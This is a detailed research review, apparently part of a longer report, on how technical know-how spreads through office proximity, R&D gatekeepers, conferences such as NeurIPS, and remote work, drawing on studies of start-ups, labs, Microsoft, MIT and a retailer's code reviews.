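The Jussieu laboratories shared a campus, and most belonged to the same university. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied 251 separate start-ups that rented offices in one large American building between 2014 and 2017. Start-ups joined a waiting list and took an office that came free, so they could hardly choose their neighbours. The researchers measured the walking distance between each pair of offices on the same floor, 10,840 pairs in all.

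The researchers could not observe conversations, so they used a database of the software tools each company's website runs on to find cases where a start-up adopted a tool that another start-up in the building already used. Start-ups within 20 metres of each other, about two offices apart, were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool from each other than pairs further apart on the same floor. When the researchers assigned closeness to pairs at random a thousand times, only two runs gave an effect as large.

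Start-ups more than 20 metres apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors. The influence may fade more gradually than this, because the researchers divided the pairs into four equal groups by distance, and 20 metres is where the nearest group ends. Common areas extended the influence. *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an increase of over 4 points for start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart if the shortest route between them passed through a kitchen or another common area. Pairs at that distance showed no increase if the route had no common area.

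Every Friday the building held a lunch for about 250 people, and its managers recorded the order in which they arrived. Start-ups with nearby offices were more likely to go to the same lunches. Start-ups were most likely to adopt each other's tools when they socialised but were otherwise unlike each other. Proximity also mattered for tools with many competing products and for tools the start-up had never used before, but it made no difference for tools with few alternatives. A neighbour's advice is most useful for the first two kinds. A web search will list many error trackers, for example, but a neighbour can say which ones caused trouble.

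### Did email flatten the curve?

Allen found that phone and email did not make up for distance. Phone calls, like meetings, became less likely with distance, so people apparently phoned mostly the colleagues they also saw. He cited his own 1989 study of a computer manufacturer with scattered sites and a 1986 study of email. His lecture slides, also on MIT OpenCourseWare, separate simple from complex information under a "bandwidth" limitation, the idea being that complicated explanations are harder to give by phone than in person.

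In 2007 Allen concluded that the curve still held, but the studies he relied on are from the 1980s, when few engineers had email and none had video calls on their desks. Also in 2007, he and the architect Gunter Henn published a book that treats office space and the organisation chart as the two tools for improving technical communication.

Newer evidence also shows an effect of distance. A 2017 MIT study found that people on campus were more likely to write papers and file patents together if they worked near each other, although collaborators may also have sought out nearby offices. The start-ups that Roche and colleagues studied are better evidence, because most of them worked in software and related fields, could easily send messages, and were choosing among tools with public documentation. Neighbours still influenced their choices, but people 40 metres away did not.

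Electronic contact seems to help people who already know each other. Separated laboratories at Jussieu could keep working together by email and occasional visits. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, takes Catalini's study as evidence that being nearby matters a lot for starting a relationship and much less for maintaining it. Studies of engineers whose firms sent them to work from home can test this more directly.

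### From colleagues to rivals

Allen based his curve on people with the same employer. If it also held for rivals, the numbers in the table would give two engineers a kilometre apart about a one in 170,000 chance of talking in a given week. But most of the steel managers Schrader surveyed had helped someone at another firm, and their mills were much more than a kilometre apart.

The steelmakers had met at association meetings and then used the phone. This is closer to the Jussieu pattern than to the Allen curve, because they had to be in the same place to get to know each other but could be far apart afterwards. For rivals, the distance between desks therefore probably matters less than whether their engineers regularly cross paths, for example in a shared building, in neighbourhood cafés or through a circle of friends. The phone data from Silicon Valley fit this, because meetings accounted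 for much of the effect of distance on citations there.

Being nearby makes it easier to ask a rival a question, but it doesn't change what the rival gives away by answering. Rivals work on the same problems, though, so they may have more to discuss than colleagues in different departments. Nobody has measured how these two differences between rivals and colleagues balance at a given distance.

The study of start-ups sharing a building comes closest to measuring how technical talk between firms falls off with distance, but only 11 per cent of the pairs were in the same industry. Roche and colleagues found that proximity mattered less between similar start-ups. Similar firms may already have known each other, or they may have been more careful about what they told a competitor next door. Outsiders can also see which tools a website runs on, so a start-up that recommended one shared its experience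 with the tool but little that it could have kept secret. The study is good evidence that neighbouring firms learn from each other over distances similar to those Allen found among colleagues, but it doesn't show that they tell each other things their owners would want to protect.

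## Who carries know-how across a firm's boundary?

A few engineers with strong ties both inside and outside their organisation bring in much of the outside technical knowledge that their colleagues use. Researchers call them gatekeepers. Thomas Allen found that engineers in the same laboratory differ greatly in how much they deal with outsiders. Most of them got their outside news from a gatekeeper, who read or heard something and then told the colleagues who could use it.

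Allen and Cohen (1969), in *Information Flow in Research and Development Laboratories*, asked staff at two laboratories whom they talked to about technical matters, and used the answers to find the "stars", the people who gave others information. The stars either had more contacts outside the organisation or read more of the technical literature than their colleagues did. According to Whelan, Teigland and colleagues, in *How Internet technologies impact information flows in R&D*, Allen counted almost 20 per cent of the staff as gatekeepers, because the people who talked most with colleagues almost always had the most outside sources too.

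The pattern held beyond those two laboratories. Allen's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare show that the engineers who talked most had significantly more regular informal contacts outside the organisation than everyone else in all seven laboratories where he checked this, and read significantly more journals in nine laboratories out of ten. Taylor (1977), in *A longitudinal analysis of technical communication in research and development*, followed 184 engineers in one laboratory for five years and also found a two-step flow.

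### Research teams and development teams

*External Communication and Project Performance* (Katz and Tushman, 1979) tests whether gatekeepers help by comparing projects with and without them at the research and development facility of a large American corporation. For fifteen weeks, 345 professionals filled in a weekly survey like Allen's, listing everyone they had talked to about work that day, inside and outside the company. Katz and Tushman counted someone as a gatekeeper if they were in the top fifth of their department both for talk with colleagues and for talk with outsiders. Nine managers rated the technical performance of the projects they knew on a scale from 1 to 7.

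The 20 projects with a gatekeeper averaged 4.70 and the 40 without one averaged 4.53, a difference that could easily be chance. But these averages combine opposite results for different kinds of work. The table shows correlations, which run from −1 (one thing always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (both always rise together). The last two columns leave out the gatekeeper, or the supervisor where the project had no gatekeeper.

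| Type of project | Projects with / without a gatekeeper | Having a gatekeeper and the project's rating | Other members' outside contact and the rating, with a gatekeeper | The same, without a gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 / 9 | −0.47 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Development | 8 / 15 | 0.51 | 0.55 | −0.21 |
| Technical service (improving existing products) | 7 / 16 | No significant relation | 0.64 | −0.03 |

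Development projects did better with a gatekeeper, but research projects did better without one. Managers rated research projects higher when the members themselves talked more to outsiders. The journal version, published under the same title (Tushman and Katz, 1980), reports the same contrast.

Katz and Tushman attribute this to language. A physicist studying glass uses much the same terms and methods as glass physicists elsewhere, so he can ask one of them directly. A development team works on problems defined by its own company, with that company's products, equipment and budget. Over the years it develops a shorthand, much like the codebook that Breschi and Lissoni described among firms that work together. Its members might say "the March fault" and all know which part cracked, which supplier made it and which customer complained. The shorthand makes talk within the team quick and precise,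 but an outsider may give advice that doesn't fit, and the team can misunderstand him because his own firm will have its own shorthand.

A gatekeeper can describe his team's problem in terms an outsider understands, then explain to his colleagues what the answer means for their product. This takes technical skill as well as good contacts. The laser builders Harry Collins studied got nothing useful from go-betweens who had never built a laser. Gatekeepers resemble the builders more than the go-betweens, because they tend to be among the best engineers in the laboratory.

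Gatekeepers also seem to help their colleagues get information from outsiders themselves. In development and technical service, outside contact by the rest of the team was associated with better ratings if the team had a gatekeeper. Katz and Tushman infer that gatekeepers coach their colleagues in dealing with outsiders. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from 15 projects and the correlations are significant only at the 10 per cent level.

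The main contrast is firmer but still rests on few projects. With 14 research projects, a correlation of −0.47 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. Trouble may also cause outside contact, since a struggling development team may phone around for help, as the superintendent with the faulty caster did. That could explain why outside contact went with poor ratings in teams without a gatekeeper, but not why the relation reversed in teams that had one.

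Technical service projects did about as well with or without a gatekeeper. Katz and Tushman suggest this is because the technology is mature and senior managers understand it well enough to bring in outside knowledge themselves. Steelmaking in the 1980s was similar in that many of the people who traded know-how were superintendents and chief engineers.

Katz and Tushman's outsiders included universities, consultants, professional societies, suppliers and customers, but they had no separate category for rivals. A rival's engineer may be easier to understand than a consultant. Two minimills with the same caster have the same parts and faults, and probably many of the same words for them, so an ordinary engineer could call the other mill without anyone to translate. Katz and Tushman expected the opposite, because firms in one industry often define the same problem differently, but their data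 cannot test this.

### Traits, careers and rewards

Allen's slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe gatekeepers as the highest technical performers in the organisation, approachable and easy to identify. They usually work at the first level of technical supervision or below. In Katz and Tushman's laboratory, between 71 and 80 per cent of the gatekeepers in each type of project were also project supervisors.

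Research by Allen and by Tushman and Scanlan (1981) found that only about half of project supervisors acted as gatekeepers. In Katz and Tushman's development and technical service projects, managers gave lower ratings to projects whose non-gatekeeper supervisors talked more to outsiders. Supervisors known for technical competence and for keeping up to date became gatekeepers because colleagues consulted them more.

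Outside contacts are not enough either. Katz and Tushman cite earlier studies in which people with many outside contacts were often isolated at work and performed poorly. In Allen's research on foreign contacts, engineers who had worked abroad and come home could link their laboratory to other countries. Visiting engineers from abroad had more obvious foreign connections, but they knew too few people in the laboratory to spread what they heard. If recruits from a rival firm are like these visitors, much of what they know will reach only their immediate colleagues at first.

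Gatekeepers need time to get to know enough people. Whelan and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that gatekeepers seldom had less than five years' experience in their organisation. Managers had little success when they formally appointed people to the role, mainly because the appointees lacked the social skills of those who had grown into it. A firm therefore cannot quickly replace a gatekeeper who leaves.

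A firm may also lose a gatekeeper by promoting him. Gatekeepers are rare at higher levels of management, presumably because senior managers have less time for journals and technical talk. Many laboratories have a "dual ladder", which offers engineers promotion along a technical track as well as a managerial one. Allen found few gatekeepers on the technical track either, although promotion there could reward them without taking them away from the work. Katz and Tushman wrote that researchers still had to study the rewards and promotion of gatekeepers, especially those who didn't want to supervise anyone.

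### What the web changed

When Allen did his research, engineers looking for outside knowledge had to go through journals or know an expert. In early 2008 Whelan and colleagues studied whether laboratories still needed gatekeepers now that every engineer could search the web. They surveyed the 76 members of an American medical device maker's development group in Ireland, received 70 replies, and then interviewed eleven of the members.

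Like Katz and Tushman, Whelan and colleagues defined gatekeepers as people in the top fifth both for talking with colleagues and for using outside sources. They found four. Another ten people were "external stars", who used outside sources a lot but talked less with colleagues, and ten more were "internal stars", who talked with colleagues a lot but used outside sources less. Whelan and colleagues conclude that the gatekeeper's job has split in two, because the web offers so much information that finding what matters has become specialised work. One external star said that sifting it took her so long that she left a well-connected colleague to spread the news.

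According to the interviews, external stars had deep knowledge of a narrow field, which they needed to recognise something new, while internal stars knew a little about many fields and could see where a discovery might fit. One engineer heard that toothpaste makers were starting to use a new plastic and thought it would make his company's catheters more flexible. The prototypes failed, but an internal star he consulted, who followed little outside news himself, noticed an unusual technique in one of them. The group applied the technique to crimping stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, and filed for a patent.

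Internal stars usually spread news by email. They included two or three sentences on why it mattered to the recipient, because many engineers saw only the first lines of a message before deciding whether to delete it. Anyone interested then came over to talk. The engineers said they could not have worked out how to use new information by email alone.

Whether the web caused the split is less certain. Whelan and colleagues compare their 6 per cent with Allen's almost 20 per cent, but under the top-fifth rule the share cannot exceed 20 per cent, and it reaches that only if the same people make up both top fifths. If inside talk and outside contact were unrelated, a fifth of a fifth, or 4 per cent, would qualify by chance. Katz and Tushman's percentages, from data collected in the 1970s, imply one gatekeeper in each of 20 projects, which is also about 6 per cent of their 345 professionals. (They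 counted only conversations, whereas Whelan and colleagues also counted reading.) The roles may therefore have been largely separate in some laboratories long before the web. Harada (2003) found a similar division at a Japanese firm, though Whelan and colleagues point out that he relied on statistics alone and did not check with the people involved.

The web did change where external stars got their news. Of them, 79 per cent used it every day, and only 21 per cent consulted an outside colleague that often. This matters for leakage because an engineer who phones a rival is expected to help in return, while reading a website creates no such obligation. But the survey asked about "internet sources" as a single category, so it didn't distinguish reading a web page from using an online forum, where engineers may also answer questions.

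### The way out

Gatekeepers are the people best placed to bring know-how into a firm, and they are also well placed to leak it, because they know what many colleagues are working on and have more outside contacts than those colleagues do. Macdonald and Williams, whose work Whelan and colleagues review, describe these contacts as mostly acquaintances whom gatekeepers cultivate for a specific purpose. An acquaintance who gets nothing useful in return may stop answering, so gatekeepers have a reason to share know-how as well as collect it. If a gatekeeper joins a rival, the old firm loses a channel that took years to build, and the rival gains someone who knows about much more than their own project.

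None of these gatekeeper studies measured what information left the firm. Katz and Tushman's professionals listed whom they had talked to but not what was said, so a consultant who solved the team's problem and a supplier who learned its plans would each have counted as one contact. The researchers also could not check these reports with the outsiders, as they did with colleagues. Whelan and colleagues asked how often people used outside sources, which covers only information coming in.

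Schrader measured the help that steel managers gave to other firms, and these managers held jobs at or above the level where most gatekeepers work. But he didn't ask how well connected they were inside their own firms, so his survey can't show whether gatekeepers gave away more know-how than other engineers.

It may even be safer for a gatekeeper to talk to outsiders than for most of his colleagues. Someone who knows the firm's projects and is technically skilled can better judge which answers would hurt it, and the careless talkers in Bouty's interviews were mostly less experienced. But he has many more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake could expose several projects. The risk may be smaller if the role has split into external stars, who know one field well but less about what everyone else is doing, and internal stars, who know a great deal but have fewer outsiders to tell.

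A firm worried about leaks might let only its gatekeepers talk to outsiders. Katz and Tushman's results suggest that this would hurt research teams, which did best when their members had their own outside contacts. Development teams without a gatekeeper seem likely to lose little, but those with one might lose something, since their other members' outside contacts were also associated with better ratings.

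## What passes between organisations at conferences?

People at conferences learn about published work they would otherwise have missed, and they form working relationships that last for years. They also tell each other things that no paper contains, but nobody has measured how much.

Conference attendees may learn about published results that they could have read but wouldn't have. They may also hear details that a paper leaves out, such as which settings failed, and meet people they later write papers with or join at another firm. Researchers can trace published results through citations and new ties through joint papers and job records, but unpublished details shared in conversation usually leave no record.

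It is hard to tell what a conference adds, because people choose which ones to attend. Two people at a computer vision conference already work on computer vision, and they might have read each other's papers or worked together anyway. The best studies therefore use cases where something other than shared interests decided who met whom, such as a storm, a random draw, a timetable clash or an airline's routes.

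### New ties

In late August 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting, which usually drew close to 3,000 presenters. The organisers gave less than 48 hours' notice, according to *Lost in the Storm*, The Iceberg's short summary of the research that followed. The programme was already complete, so economists knew who would have met.

In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018) compared academics due at the cancelled meeting with others who took part in earlier years or in a similar annual meeting, 17,467 people in all, before and after 2012. The cancellation made people 16 per cent less likely to write an article with somebody else on the programme. A *Times Higher Education* article, also called *Lost in the storm*, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. By that estimate, the political scientists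 due to attend would have published 624 joint papers if the meeting had gone ahead, but they published only 548, or 12 per cent fewer. The percentages differ at least partly because the first measures how likely people were to co-author and the second counts papers.

The loss was greatest for people who worked on closely related subjects at distant universities, because they had plenty to discuss and few other chances to do so. By contrast, Catalini thought that similar laboratories at Jussieu already knew each other, perhaps because they shared a campus.

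The storm shows that conferences create partnerships but doesn't show how much contact a partnership needs. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) tested one short meeting, the randomised 90-minute session at Harvard Medical School that Catalini cited. The session raised the chance that a given pair would apply for a grant together by 75 per cent, from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent. A room of 40 people contains 780 possible pairs, so a session of that size would produce about one extra joint application.

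The effect was larger for pairs in the same specialisation. These scientists worked at the same institution and could easily have found each other, but many apparently had not.

Both studies measure new ties between academics, who gain from writing papers together and lose little. Rival firms have less to gain from joint papers. Among computer science conference papers with a company author, 53 per cent also have an academic author, and only about 10 per cent have an author from a second company. Two engineers from competing firms who get on well at a conference are more likely to phone each other than to publish together, and neither study would have counted the calls.

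### Published work

Lopez de Leon and McQuillin used the same hurricane to test whether a conference helps the papers presented there. According to *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022), they found that presentation raised a paper's chance of at least one citation within four years by five percentage points. But the cancellation removed the talks, the dinners and the chance meetings together, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. The papers were also work in progress, and comments from the audience may have improved them. The economists could track citations for only 27 per cent of the papers.

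Teplitskiy and colleagues used scheduling conflicts to separate the effect of seeing a talk from the effect of the rest of the conference. Their data came from Confer, an app that 25 computer science conferences offered to their participants. Users "Liked" papers that interested them, and the app gave them a personal schedule. Someone who Liked two talks in the same slot could see only one, but still went to the same coffee breaks and could read both papers online.

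The researchers matched 2,481 users to their later publications and checked whether they cited the papers they had Liked, 83,726 Likes in all. In their model, the chance that a person cites a paper is

P(cite) = paper's average + person's average + τ/(n + 1)

where n is the number of other talks the person Liked in the same slot and τ is the effect of being free to see the talk. With no clash the person gets the whole of τ, with one clash half of it, and with two a third. The two averages remove the influence of good papers and of people who cite a lot. What remains is the difference between people who had a clash over a given paper and people who did not.

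The researchers also used the app to study chance learning. Most people who come for one talk stay for the rest of the session, so they hear papers they never Liked. The table gives the percentage of papers that users cited, split into those they would have cited anyway and those they cited because they could attend.

| Time since the conference | Liked papers: cited anyway | Liked papers: extra from the talk | Other papers in the session: cited anyway | Other papers in the session: extra from the talk |
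|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 years | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Within two years, being able to attend a talk raised citations of papers that users had Liked by about 60 per cent and more than doubled citations of the others. By the study's estimate, the talks led to about 935 citations of papers people had come to hear and about 410 of papers they had not, so about 30 per cent of these citations came from chance exposure.

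The extra citations grew for five years, whereas they should have shrunk if talks only led people to read papers sooner. So a talk seems to draw attention to work that the listener would otherwise never have noticed. After nine years the estimate for Liked papers was smaller and could be zero, but only the 2013 conferences were old enough to include.

Nearly all the chance learning concerned work close to the listener's own. The talk added 1.9 percentage points for the quarter of the other papers most similar to what the listener had already published, and almost nothing for the less similar half. At conferences, people therefore mainly learn what others in their own field are doing, and in industry those others are often their competitors.

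People who find a talk they really want to see may not bother to mark anything else in that slot. The talks without a clash would then be the ones people cared about most, which would exaggerate the effect. Teplitskiy and colleagues were aware of this possibility. Listeners may also cite a speaker partly out of courtesy, or because they talked afterwards, so the result may partly reflect conversation, though it is mainly about published content.

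### What companies take home

Baruffaldi and Poege (2024), in *Like Stars*, asked whether companies learn at conferences too. They collected the papers and sponsors of 6,846 computer science conferences held between 1996 and 2010, in which 4,800 firms took part by having an author on the programme or by sponsoring. For each conference a firm took part in, they found up to two others that it had not, matched by year, subject, size and quality. They checked whether the firm's patents cited papers from the conference it took part in more often than papers from the matched ones.

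A firm was 0.12 percentage points more likely to cite a paper within five years if the paper had appeared at a conference the firm took part in. This is a large difference, because the average chance was 0.17 per cent. But authors may choose conferences where they expect to meet firms that already follow their work.

Baruffaldi and Poege used direct flights to separate the effect of appearing at the same conference from a paper's usefulness to the firm. Facebook, for example, took part in the 2009 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, now called NeurIPS, in Vancouver. Researchers in London could fly there direct, while researchers in Xiamen could not. The direct flight makes the London paper more likely to reach Facebook's staff but does not change how useful it is to them. Across the sample, a direct flight raised the chance that authors presented at the firm's conference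 by 6.9 percentage points. Dividing the effect of flights on citations by 6.9 per cent gives an effect of appearing at the same conference of 0.30 percentage points.

The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.54. Baruffaldi and Poege suggest the estimate is higher than the simple one because authors deterred by a long journey are people the firm would seldom meet otherwise.

Most firms gained nothing measurable, as the breakdown by type of participation shows.

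| What the firm contributed | Added chance of citing a paper from the conference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One paper | 0.01 (could be chance) |
| Sponsorship only | 0.36 (could be chance) |
| Two to four papers | 0.87 |
| Five or more papers | 1.97 |
| Sponsorship and at least one paper | 2.98 |

This pattern resembles know-how trading, in which the firms with something to offer get the most back. Some firms told Baruffaldi and Poege that they presented good work partly in return for what they had learned from others. However, the flights made it partly a matter of chance which authors attended, but not how much each firm contributed. A firm that sends five papers to a conference already cares about the field and will read its work more closely whoever it meets. The fifty largest firms showed no measurable learning from conferences where they were only sponsors or had a single paper,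 so size alone does not explain the pattern, though interest in the subject still might.

Other results suggest that meeting people mattered as well as hearing papers. Firms became more likely to cite the authors' earlier work, which was already public. Firms that contributed heavily also became more likely to publish with the authors and to hire them, although the effect on hiring was not significant across all firms. They picked up less from teams with more women, which Baruffaldi and Poege connect to research on how conference socialising favours men. A firm that learned only by reading the proceedings would have little reason to learn less from those teams.

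After a shared conference, papers by other companies were, if anything, more likely than academic papers to be cited in a firm's patents, but the difference was only weakly significant. Joint research with those companies was less likely, so firms may follow their rivals' published work closely at conferences without then working with them.

### Company staff at AI conferences

NeurIPS was already a large meeting place for company researchers before the current race between AI labs. In 2017 it had 84 sponsors, who paid $1.76 million in total, about twice as much as the year before. A top-tier sponsorship cost $80,000. Google had 75 papers there that year by 86 of its scientists, and Baruffaldi and Poege estimate that the company spent about $260,000 to take part, including wages. Google said that more than 500 of its employees would attend in 2019. It reported more than 170 papers in 2021,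 when Meta had 83.

Baruffaldi and Poege interviewed more than 50 people at a computer vision conference in 2018 and at NeurIPS 2019. Sponsors used these conferences to recruit, mostly among doctoral students and young researchers. Several recruiters had tried going without their firm's scientists and found that few researchers would talk to them. Firms therefore sent scientists to the booths, and some large sponsors also ran workshops and social events. A researcher looking for a job could spend an evening with potential colleagues from several rival firms.

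According to the interviews, firms also controlled what they presented. Most had colleagues review papers for quality before submission, and patent staff often checked whether to file for a patent first. The researchers who presented seldom worked on products. Research tied to products was normally a trade secret, and the few product researchers Baruffaldi and Poege met would not present their work or talk about it.

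After a conference, researchers often wrote a report or gave a presentation for colleagues who had stayed at home, and some firms kept a database of who had attended which conference and what they thought of it. Firms were deliberately organising the kind of sharing that gatekeepers do informally. A remark that one person heard at a poster could reach a whole department within weeks.

All of this evidence describes NeurIPS up to 2021. Language models have become far more commercially valuable since then, and labs may now give their staff stricter instructions or send different people. The older interviews therefore cannot show how freely lab researchers talk at conferences in 2026.

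### Unpublished detail

No study measures how much unpublished detail people exchange at NeurIPS or any other conference. Citations can't record it, because a researcher who learns over dinner that a rival spent three months on a method and gave up has nothing to cite. The time he saves doesn't appear in any database. The rolling method that one minimill lost at a trade association meeting also left no citation or database record.

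The product researchers' silence in the interviews at the AI conferences suggests that people guarded the most valuable know-how even in a friendly setting. But they were telling outside academics what they would discuss, and might have answered a trusted former colleague differently. Firms can also review slides before a talk, but not what their researchers say in conversation.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking people soon after a conference what they had heard that was not in any paper. Combining this survey with data on timetable clashes or direct flights, which affect who attends, would also show whether people learned these things because of the conference.

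What passes between organisations at conferences matters more the less a firm publishes. If a lab keeps its results out of print, other people at a conference can learn little from its talks, but they still meet its staff. Conversation and new ties would then account for most of what leaves the lab there. Keeping staff away would stop both, but the lab would also miss published work they would have come across and people they might have recruited.

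## What is lost when engineers work remotely?

Engineers who work from home seem to keep in touch with their closest colleagues but make fewer new contacts. Inexperienced engineers also lose some of the teaching they got from people sitting nearby, while experienced ones often get more done. It is much less clear whether rivals learn less as a result, because most researchers have studied engineers within a single organisation.

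Much of the evidence comes from the pandemic, which emptied offices in March 2020 regardless of what people were working on, much as the hurricane had kept political scientists from their conference. But it also closed schools and caused stress, so researchers had to separate the effect of working at home from the pandemic's other effects.

### Microsoft and MIT

At Microsoft, 18 per cent of employees already worked remotely before the company sent everyone else home. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, by Yang, Holtz and colleagues, used them as a comparison group, much as Marx and colleagues had used other states in their study of Michigan. The data covered more than 61,000 employees, according to a Berkeley press release, *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021). The data included records of emails,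 messages, calls and meetings, but not their content.

Remote work cut the share of collaboration time that Microsoft employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter, for example from 20 per cent to 15 per cent. Employees added new collaborators more slowly, dropped fewer old ones and formed more connections within their own group. They spent about 5 per cent less time in meetings and calls, and wrote more emails and messages. These figures may overstate the lasting effect, because the employees sent home had to learn to work remotely in a hurry, while the comparison group already knew how.

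Colleagues' remote work contributed as much to many of these changes as an engineer's own did, so returning to a half-empty office restores only part of what the engineer lost.

Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, studied the emails of 2,834 researchers at MIT from December 2019 to July 2021. They treated two people as linked on a given day if each had emailed the other, and called the link a weak tie if the two had no contact in common. Sociologists have thought such ties important since Mark Granovetter wrote about them in 1973, because close colleagues tend to hear the same news and an acquaintance in another circle may have heard something different.

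When MIT halted research on campus on 23 March 2020, the daily number of weak ties immediately fell by 6.2 per cent, and the number of new ones fell by 38.7 per cent, from about 98 a day to about 60. Carmody and colleagues estimated the total loss by using weekend emails, which people had mostly sent from home even before the closure, to predict what weekday traffic would have been without it. By July 2021 the shortfall was about 5,000 weak ties, or nearly two per researcher. This total is rough because the prediction used only three months of emails from before the closure.

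The loss of new ties was clearest between people in different laboratories less than 150 metres apart, who used to run into each other. New ties between people further apart, who had seldom met by chance, did not fall significantly. This is good evidence that the empty campus was the cause, because childcare or illness are unlikely to have affected people in nearby laboratories more than others. Within laboratories, new weak ties increased, probably because people now put in emails what they used to say aloud.

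MIT reopened in September 2021, though in many laboratories people came in at most three days a week. Weak ties rose more sharply than they had the previous September, and a larger share of the new ones were between neighbours. But the total number of new ties was no higher than Carmody and colleagues had predicted from the year before. MIT still restricted shared meals and travel was difficult, so these weeks are not a fair test of ordinary hybrid work.

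The losses in both places may come from fewer chance meetings, even though people working at home still have unplanned conversations. At Microsoft, remote work increased the time people spent on unscheduled calls. But an engineer has to think of someone before calling them, whereas in a corridor he meets whoever happens to be there.

### Teaching and output

Teammates who work remotely may stay in touch but teach each other less. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) studied software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Colleagues there review each important code change and leave written comments. Around the time the offices closed, 1,055 engineers received 174,014 comments on 29,809 of these changes.

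Some teams sat in one building, and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often because no desk near the team was free when somebody joined. While the offices were open, engineers on the one-building teams received 23.9 per cent more comments per program. When everyone began working from home, most of this advantage disappeared, and the researchers estimate that losing it cut feedback by 18.3 per cent, or about one and a half comments per program. The whole loss was in comments from teammates, with no such difference in comments from other colleagues, whose distance had changed equally for everyone. The fall was larger among comments likely to be useful, as predicted by software trained on outside engineers' ratings.

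Being a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback between engineers as much as being several states apart, as the Allen curve would suggest. Two engineers in the same building also exchanged 14.5 per cent less feedback if anyone on their team was in the other building, probably because the team then held its short daily meeting by video.

At Microsoft, by contrast, remote staff communicated more with their closest contacts. The two results may be compatible, because Yang and colleagues counted contacts and hours, while Emanuel and colleagues could read the comments, and people can exchange many messages without asking for an explanation. At the retailer, engineers on one-building teams asked 48 per cent more follow-up questions about their reviews while the offices were open.

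Explaining things takes time, mostly that of senior engineers. Senior engineers on one-building teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main code than those on split teams, a large gap given that the average engineer wrote about two. The gap disappeared once everyone worked from home.

The retailer later required its engineers to come in two days a week in 2022 and three in 2023, but they averaged only 0.6 and 1.9 days. Emanuel and colleagues compared teams whose members were all based at headquarters with teams that had someone elsewhere. They found little difference under the two-day rule, but under the three-day rule, engineers on the headquarters teams wrote better code and less of it.

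| Measure under the three-day rule | Headquarters teams compared with distributed teams | Engineers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Programs adding files that somebody deleted within six months (15% on average) | 2.2 percentage points fewer | Under 29: 4.6 points fewer |
| Programs that the firm withdrew at once because of a fault (3.5% on average) | 1.4 percentage points fewer | New to the firm: 2.7 points fewer |
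| Programs written per month | 0.91 fewer, or 11.7% | 29 or older: 1.4 fewer |

These effects are statistically significant, though not by a wide margin, and they come from one firm. The rule may also have brought fewer people together than one might expect. On a typical day, engineers on headquarters teams were in the office with 27 per cent of their teammates, and those on distributed teams with 13 per cent. Only 1 per cent of distributed teams had everyone present at least one day a month, against 58 per cent of headquarters teams. An order to return to the office therefore does little to bring together a team whose members live in different cities.

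Emanuel and colleagues think the difference between junior and senior engineers explains why other studies of remote work disagree. Studies of experienced workers tend to find higher output at home. Studies that look at the quality of work, especially by less experienced people, find smaller gains or even losses. A firm that measures only this year's output may therefore conclude that remote work does no harm.

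### New ideas

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav tested whether video makes it harder to think up ideas together. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, they recruited 1,490 people at a telecommunications company's sites in five countries and paired them at random, either face to face or by video. Each pair thought up product ideas and chose one to submit to the company. The pairs in the same room came up with more ideas, and more creative ones. The pairs on video were no worse at choosing among their ideas, and Scientific American reports that the ideas they submitted were as good.

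In *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation*, a commentary on the experiment, Horvát and Uzzi (2022) report that Brucks and Levav think the screen limits how much information partners can share. Random pairing makes the experiment strong evidence about video calls. But the experiment does not measure the ideas people miss because they never meet, since the experimenters had already brought the partners together and given them a task.

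In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) studied real projects using 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications. Teams working in one place more often produced disruptive work, which later researchers cite instead of what came before it. Distant teams more often developed existing ideas. This may be partly because people choose distant partners for different kinds of projects. A scientist who already has an idea may look for a specialist in another country to run one measurement, and the resulting paper would be unlikely to be disruptive even if they worked in the same place.

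Long-distance teams were also becoming common well before the pandemic. Clancy reports in *The Internet and Access to Distant Ideas* that the average distance between the inventors named on a patent tripled between 1975 and 2015, and thinks the internet is probably the reason. The pandemic seems to have continued the trend. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) found that scientists collaborated over longer distances afterwards, but that the resulting papers had less impact. This evidence is limited, because few years have passed since then and the pandemic disrupted science in other ways too.

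App developers provide the clearest contrary case. Song (2026), in *Remote Work*, used job advertisements to identify when firms adopted remote work, then compared their apps before and after. Remote work increased both major releases and new features per app, and the new features were no less original. Firms choose when to go remote, so some may have done so as part of a wider reorganisation. The gains were larger for teams that had taken part in open-source projects, where programmers who rarely meet split the work into separate pieces. Song's result doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' finding, because a new app feature is a much smaller step than a disruptive patent.

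### Flows between firms

None of these studies measured what engineers told people at other firms. The nearest thing to an estimate comes from Atkin and colleagues, who used their Silicon Valley phone data to study people who worked at the office on some days and at home on others. On office days, these people had about a 21 per cent chance in any half-hour of being in the same place as someone else working from an office. On days at home, the chance was about 4 per cent.

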